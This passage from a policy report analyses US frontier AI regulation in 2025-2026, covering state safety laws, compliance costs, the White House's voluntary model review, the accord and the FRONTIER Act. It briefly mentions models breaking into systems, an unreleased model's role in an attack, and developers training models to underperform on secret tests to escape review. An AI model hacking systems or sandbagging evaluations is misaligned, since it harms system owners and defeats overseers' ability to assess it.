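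The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) restored the audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. New York and Illinois both copied California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

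| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers pay for the state's oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
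| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The text from the New York State Senate gives officials no power to reject a company because its models are unsafe, which a licensing system could give them. A large developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

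The New York law could become more expensive to comply with without a new vote, because it lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. Most of the cost would fall on large developers, but the office's power isn't limited to them, so it could also add paperwork for smaller frontier developers.

The Illinois auditor must check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must also assess the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

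An audit like this can show that a company follows its procedures without showing that the procedures are good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years.

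All three laws list subjects that a developer's framework must address, such as protecting unreleased model weights, but don't specify how much protection is enough. Because developers write their own frameworks, they have some control over the cost of compliance. A developer could promise two weeks of testing instead of two months and be less likely to break its promise. This flexibility makes compliance more affordable for newcomers, but it also gives every developer a reason to promise less.

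### California's auditor laws

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could make outside assessment more common. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. The law takes effect in January 2027, and California's Government Operations Agency will run the system. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

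Neither law has the same purpose as the Illinois audit, which is mandatory for large developers. SB 813 lets developers choose whether to be verified, and verification could help a little-known small company reassure customers. But if every buyer started to demand it, developers would in effect have to pay for it to enter the market. A hypothetical $200,000 assessment would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million.

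If the standards for registering auditors were so demanding that only a few firms qualified, those firms could charge more, much as Stigler thought licensed occupations would. Low standards would reduce prices but make the assessments less useful. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set both minimum and more advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Confidentiality also matters, because a small developer may have little to protect except its methods. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 would have let auditors share a client's information only in certain cases, such as answering a subpoena.

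### What compliance might cost

None of the three state laws includes an estimate of developers' compliance costs. For comparable work under the European Parliament's draft AI Act, The Future Society estimated a cost of €1.4 million (roughly $1.5 million) for a model trained with 10^26 operations. This is probably high for California's SB 53, because the draft's duties were broader in several ways. However, the estimate covers only one model, and a developer that releases several a year may have to repeat some of the work.

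The table also includes hypothetical figures for an Illinois audit and for New York's charges. The New York figure is based on an assumed $5 million a year in state oversight spending, divided equally among ten developers.

| Item | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's estimate for one large model | $1.5 million | 0.3% | 0.015% |
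| Illinois audit (hypothetical) | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York's charge (hypothetical) | $0.5 million | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Total | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Maximum for a later one in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The burden is heavier for the company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, as the entrenchment claim predicts, but it is small for both companies. At Heim and Koessler's price, $3 million is about 4% of the cost of renting computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations.

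How New York and Illinois divide their charges among large developers could matter more than the size of the charges suggests. Both laws require large developers to pay "pro rata" shares, but neither defines whether those shares are equal or based on revenue. If they are equal, a new challenger would pay as much as Google. If they are based on revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay a twentieth of what a company with $10 billion paid, which would remove the smaller company's disadvantage.

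The state penalties also favour the biggest companies. The maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, while the EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay a state fine than to delay an important release, although a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

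### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had just published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. In a post on X, Sacks wrote that the company used fear to promote regulation and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

Amodei replied a week later, pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold, which he cited again in August 2026. He also wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He added that Anthropic preferred a national standard but didn't think the states should wait for Congress.

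The text of SB 53 supports Amodei's point about cost. Anthropic earned much more than $500 million in 2025 and had to comply with the law in full, while almost no startups had duties under it. His point about customers is weaker, because a company might want thousands of startups to buy its model and still prefer that none of them build a competing one.

Sacks had a better argument about the influence of existing companies. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law made this practice mandatory. Anthropic would have had less to change than a large company without a framework. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had frameworks too, so Anthropic would have gained little advantage over its main competitors.

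Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wider group of state laws, many of them not about frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They thought a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill exempted companies that the federal government classifies as small businesses, but it would still have covered far more companies than SB 53. Anthropic's support for SB 53 isn't evidence that it wanted laws like HB 1709.

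A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly could favour large developers without raising anyone's costs. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that the developer didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. To qualify, a developer must have trained a frontier model, defined as one that used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. If a smaller model caused the same harm, its developer would not have this protection. Regulatory capture in state AI laws could therefore also take the form of benefits reserved for companies above a threshold.

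### "Little Tech" and the political committees

Andreessen Horowitz says it represents what it calls "Little Tech". *The Little Tech Agenda*, a July 2024 essay by the firm's founders, argued that startups lack the money and staff that large companies use to influence government and comply with rules. The firm wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason to doubt that regulating use would be cheaper for startups. A law about hiring or lending may cover anyone who sells software for those uses, even if they have never trained a model. Simply enforcing existing laws against fraud or discrimination would add less paperwork than a bill like HB 1709, so whether startups would save money depends on how use is regulated. Andreessen Horowitz also has interests beyond small companies, since it has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

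In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in initial funding. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political committees that year.

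On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The sum shows that Anthropic takes the issue seriously, but not whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage.

These alliances don't fit a simple contest between startups and incumbents. A leading startup investor and the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, funded the same campaign, while one of OpenAI's closest competitors funded the opposing one. If state safety laws reliably protected incumbents, one would expect OpenAI's president and Meta to support them. Both could still have wanted a national law that suited them better, and because the campaigns also deal with other issues, donations are a rough guide to donors' views of a particular bill.

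### Fifty sets of rules

The argument for a single national standard starts with the fixed cost of complying with each state's law. If each state had its own AI law that cost $50,000 a year to understand and follow, a company selling software in all 50 states would pay $2.5 million a year. That is 25% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in revenue, but 0.025% for a company with $10 billion. The startup might sell in only a few states, leaving the rest of the market to larger companies.

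In 2025 opponents of state AI laws tried to persuade Congress to act on this argument. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump argued that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for startups.

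The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked for a legislative proposal on preemption. It did not cancel any state law, since normally only Congress or a court applying federal law or the Constitution can do that. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the changes she had agreed with legislators.

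The usual reply, that these laws exempt startups, is correct for California, New York and Illinois. A startup that has never trained a model with 10^26 operations has no duties as a developer under any of the three, so passing the same law in 47 more states would cost it almost nothing. It would cost large developers more, mostly through repeated filings and charges.

Even large developers face rules that vary less than the number of states suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. A company could use much of the same framework in each state and report every serious incident within 72 hours. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding their own rules, though California's ban covers only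 rules about catastrophic risk.

State laws may become less similar. New York's regulator can add requirements, California may change its definitions, and another state could choose a lower compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a common definition of frontier models, based on the capabilities that create the risks. California and New York can already let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its own law, but only if that standard also required comparable audits.

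The startups' complaint is more convincing when it concerns laws on hiring, lending, chatbots and other uses of AI, which can apply to a company that has never trained a model. Overriding those laws could save a startup a significant amount of money, but it would also remove protections for job applicants and customers. Startups would save almost nothing if only the three frontier laws were overridden, and nearly all the benefit would go to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

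## The White House's voluntary review and accord, June to September 2026

While state legislatures wrote binding rules for large developers, the Trump administration asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers of the most capable models to let the government test those models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, gives the date as 3 June, but the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated 2 June.

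### The June order

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing a broader plan, with a formal government role in vetting all new models, and that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Those three companies heard about the policy roughly a month before the order became public. In late May, the White House abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the final order, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

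Under the final order, officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies, give officials access to it, and help them choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access.

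This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could cover an efficiently trained model that falls below the compute thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. But the threshold is classified, and officials will share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). With a compute threshold, a startup can tell before training whether its model will be covered, but it cannot tell whether the White House will want to review it.

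The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Many reports instead describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before public release. If the trusted partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days, the public would wait up to 60 days. A security startup that wasn't a trusted partner could spend the second month competing against companies that already had the model.

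The order rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence or other permit for developing or releasing a model, and it sets no penalty for declining to take part. But the government has other powers. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July.

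A company that has seen a competitor lose two products has good reason to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). That is an overstatement for most developers, because officials are unlikely to want to test their models. It is more accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are in one respect worse off than applicants for an ordinary licence, who can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

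### Sacks, Ball and official warnings

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the argument in Washington turned to Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the United States had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could win in AI the same way, with targeted measures to address risks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted this as a reply to Anthropic. In June, the company had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, but Chinese developers would not have to wait for American approval.

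Sacks soon also criticized Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation. Ball had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and was now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He predicted that the administration would eventually decide that its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit his new employer. Ball clarified that he did not think "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

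Accounts differ on what Ball originally meant. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that he recommended the strategy and retracted it after criticism from Yann LeCun and others. If he was only making a prediction, Sacks's charge fails. Ball also noted that the Pentagon and other agencies had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had understood the message. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded by calling Ball a "village idiot", which suggests that OpenAI had not captured the officials involved.

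This kind of discouragement can work without a law. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the NSA and the White House's cyber office had considered an official advisory against Chinese models. After such a warning, a bank's lawyers might reject Kimi K3 to avoid trouble with regulators, even if the bank planned to run it on its own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain customers as a result.

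An advisory would therefore help incumbents more directly than any of the three state laws. But the weak safeguards that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 are also a safety reason to issue one. A warning that cited results like these and applied to any model with the same weakness would be easier to defend than one based on the developer's nationality.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argued that customers who can run a model themselves depend less on a single supplier.

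The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more researchers can find faults in a model when its weights are open. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, though they accepted targeted legal action against companies that use unlawful means to extract value from closed models.

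Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. The final list also includes Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many startups. Anthropic did not sign.

Four of the five main incumbents thus publicly opposed restrictions that could have removed some of their competitors. This counts against the idea that large AI companies are united in wanting such restrictions, but signing a letter takes little effort. Some signatories also had a commercial interest in opposing them. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to such companies.

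The letter never mentions China, so OpenAI's signature is little evidence of its position on Chinese models in particular. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported the day before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning about cheaper Chinese models, and that one OpenAI executive had predicted a "dystopian hellscape" if Chinese open technology became dominant. Yet when journalists asked Greg Brockman that same day about a ban on Chinese models, he said that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

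Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Dario Amodei wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

### What officials showed companies on 4 August

Eleven days after the letter, officials went through the finished framework with AI companies at the White House, but they have not published it. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' anonymous sources. Three such sources described the exemption for open models to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account.

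| Feature of the framework | Basis |
|---|---|
| Companies take part voluntarily | Text of the June order |
| It was complete by the deadline | A White House official, whom Axios does not name |
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| It exempts open-weight models | Unnamed sources in several outlets |
| The exemption includes Chinese open-weight models | Unnamed sources in The Straits Times |
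| Companies keep the model in a secure environment during the review, log who uses it and limit employees' access | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Unnamed sources in Axios |

The reports agree on the main points, which makes them more credible, although some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people. They differ slightly on the exemption, which Ramkumar described as covering open models from American companies, while The Straits Times included Chinese ones. This hardly matters if the framework covers only closed models, because Kimi K3 would fall outside it either way.

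According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. A developer and the White House could therefore disagree about whether a model is covered, and the developer would have no published rule to cite.

### Who bears the delay

The review's costs fall on the strongest closed developers, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a new model would bring in $100 million in its first month, a 30-day delay could cost its developer up to $100 million. That is more than 30 times the hypothetical $3 million cost for a large developer to comply with the state laws.

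Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes it harder to fit the review into the normal development schedule. The limits on employees' access could add to the burden, since developers use their own unreleased models for research. But these limits would address the risk from unreleased models, which most rules don't cover. Nolan notes that one such model was partly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

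Open-weight competitors avoid all of this. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so a month's delay could use up between a seventh and a quarter of a closed developer's lead. The loss may be smaller, because competitors cannot distil a new model until they can access it.

The entrenchment claim predicts the opposite. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the framework raises the leading companies' costs but not those of their open-weight rivals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

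The exemption also makes it hard to argue that the consulted companies captured the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, yet the final framework covers their products and exempts their competitors. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia, which makes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, has more to gain from it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the meeting, according to Mitchell, though that doesn't show he caused the exemption.

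Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the closest thing to an official explanation. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and the framework had to be flexible. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours. His argument supports keeping the review voluntary, but it doesn't explain why developers of open models should be excluded from it.

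### The models outside the review

Including open-weight models would probably not have brought in many Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). The framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the American government. Officials can also test a Chinese model without its developer's cooperation once the developer offers it online, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3.

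The exemption matters more for American developers such as Nvidia, because they would have reason to cooperate. The framework reportedly also cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after release, so it provides no later check on them either.

Amodei's proposal to review both kinds of model would close this part of the coverage gap and also suit Anthropic commercially. Whoever proposed them, even identical tests could be harder for open developers to pass, because users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards and a careful tester would have to judge the model without them.

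Officials told companies on 4 August that they might extend the framework to open models, according to unnamed people who spoke to Mitchell. On 12 August, WIRED reported on an extension to frontier-level open models. The White House has not announced this extension, so it does not appear to have happened. But the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so officials could have revised it without the public knowing.

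### Rules that smaller labs cannot read

Forlini's sources said various smaller companies attended the August discussions along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Both may be right, since Axios describes more than one meeting. Either way, companies the White House didn't invite had to rely on press reports.

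Nolan found that smaller and open-source labs also worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. If they can't, the exemption saves them a month's delay but also denies them a way to reassure customers. So far this is only a fear expressed by anonymous labs, but officials could reduce the problem by letting any developer volunteer for a test.

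Keeping the terms secret gives the invited companies another advantage. OpenAI can plan a release around the review because its staff have seen the terms and know the officials. A small closed developer that unexpectedly builds a model that is very good at hacking would have to learn the terms after its product was finished, while the release waited. Investors might also hesitate to fund a company if they cannot tell when its product could go on sale.

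Supporters of the secrecy cite national security and the framework's changing nature. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review, but weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, made this distinction to Mitchell. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework.

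The framework therefore gives some support to the entrenchment claim because the invited companies gain access and reputation, even though its direct burden falls on incumbents. The government could remove much of this advantage by publishing the procedure, while still keeping the test itself secret.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to set up:

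- controls during training and use that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

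The accord applies to companies, unlike the August framework, which depends on how a developer releases a model. It therefore includes Nvidia and Meta, even though both have published open-weight models. The two companies can apply all four steps while they train a model, but not to copies that other people download.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compared it with the voluntary commitments of 2023. He thought it went further in one respect, because the companies agreed to bring in outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. But he asked why anyone should trust self-policing when, that summer, companies had mostly discovered their models' break-ins after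 they happened.

The accord also has only six signatories, while 16 companies eventually signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. Mistral, small startups and Chinese developers are also absent, although one Chinese developer, Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments. Baker Botts notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

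For signatories that the Illinois law covers, the main new cost may be hiring an auditor earlier. The accord's target for independent audits is the end of 2026, while Illinois will require them from January 2028. Companies outside the accord avoid this cost unless large customers begin to expect an audit from every supplier.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The accord gives the agency no new powers, but, as with the 2023 commitments, it could act against a signatory that made false claims.

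The companies later agreed on dates with officials, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then.

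## Proposals for binding federal rules, July to December 2026

While officials were preparing the White House's voluntary review, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would set binding rules for frontier developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other original sponsors, two from each party.

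The bill grew out of a much broader draft Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft put binding duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and displaced state laws on AI development for three years. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up and put the safety rules in a separate bill.

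### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by leaving them out. The bill doesn't mention computing used to generate training text, one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds.

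Developers above the threshold fall into three tiers, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay fees; report risks from using models internally |
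| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The federal bill's revenue test for the large tier works out to about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in the three state laws. Some well-funded challengers that have only basic duties in California would therefore need a framework and a yearly audit. If this cost $3 million a year, a company at the bottom of the large tier would spend the equivalent of 18% of its revenue but less than 1% of its AI spending, which averages $333 million a year. AI spending is a better guide to what the company can afford, because investors are evidently covering most of its costs.

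A developer has to meet both tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory with no customers would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion, as Safe Superintelligence might if it raised enough money. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill could cover such a laboratory. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies to developers of very large models if either their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

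The FRONTIER Act may also have a loophole. The revenue and spending of affiliates count towards the tests, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is otherwise connected to it, "through an intermediary". A literal reading might exclude a direct parent company. A court might reject that reading, and Congress could easily correct the wording.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. This would stop the law from gradually reaching small companies as computing gets cheaper, which was Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft. It would also prevent the official from extending the law to smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous.

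The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. A company that publishes the weights of a previously closed model could have to file a new report, because the bill lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. But most open-weight models were trained with far less than 10^26 operations, so their developers would have no duties under the bill.

### Audits, assessments and penalties

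The yearly audit in the large tier, like the one Illinois will require, checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An assessor for the top tier must judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. This assessment partly answers Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint that no law requires adequate safety practices.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could help companies that already have many customers. A model with a billion users may have larger benefits than an equally risky one from a newcomer, so an assessor might accept more risk from the widely used model. The problem would arise only among companies in the top tier, and the Commerce Department could reduce it by setting stricter minimum requirements.

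Assessors would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses, and the assessor would have seven more days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets no penalty for failing to correct a weakness, although the regulations might require correction. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

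Developers would choose their own auditors and assessors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a panel on 1 December that the state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest in such arrangements (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act would forbid an auditor and a developer in the large tier from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payments that depend on the result. To be licensed, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

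The bill would punish small companies that break the rules more harshly than California's SB 53 does. Any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, while SB 53 has no civil penalty for those below $500 million in revenue. A small company that sent an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. A judge might impose much less, but the possibility of such a large penalty could worry investors. Congress could keep the reporting duty and set a lower maximum penalty for the lowest tier.

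### Could a shortage of assessors block entry?

Even a company that can afford an assessor may not be able to find one. If the government licensed only three, for example, and the incumbents had hired them all, a newcomer might wait years. In Stigler's airline and trucking examples, officials refused permission to new firms, but a shortage of assessors could have a similar effect without any refusal.

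The independence requirement could make a shortage more likely, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

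The bill reduces this risk mainly by requiring licensed assessors only for the top tier. It also delays the requirement until a year after the government licenses the first assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement". Assessors could subcontract specialised work, which might let a small organisation accept a large client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on the number of assessors, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

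The bill would also protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This protection should attract more assessors, since few could afford to insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

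A weakness of the delay is that the one-year period would begin for every company in the top tier as soon as one licensed assessor had room for one client. If six companies needed assessors and the only licensed one could serve two, the other four would be breaking the law when the year ended. A company that reached the top tier later would have only 90 days to find an assessor, even if all of them were busy.

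Such a company could still release its models, but at the maximum penalty it would owe $365 million a year, about 11% of average annual spending for a company at the bottom of the tier. It could also pay an assessor more to expand or to take the company on before another client. A shortage of assessors would therefore be expensive for a rising competitor but probably wouldn't keep it out of the market.

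The objection may be stronger in the large tier. Its auditors don't need a licence, but they must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Few auditors may qualify, and the bill doesn't provide for a delay if there is a shortage. A company that has just passed $50 million in revenue would have 90 days to find an auditor if it reached the tier after the law's first year.

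The EU's Code of Practice has a simpler solution: it excuses signatories that cannot find a qualified tester. Congress could likewise excuse developers that have tried and failed to hire an auditor or assessor. The government would have to check these claims, because incumbents might also say they could not find one.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order any frontier developer to stop or limit its work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Its definition of a catastrophe is close to California's.

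A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could act without warning if the danger was too immediate. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to reach a decision within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

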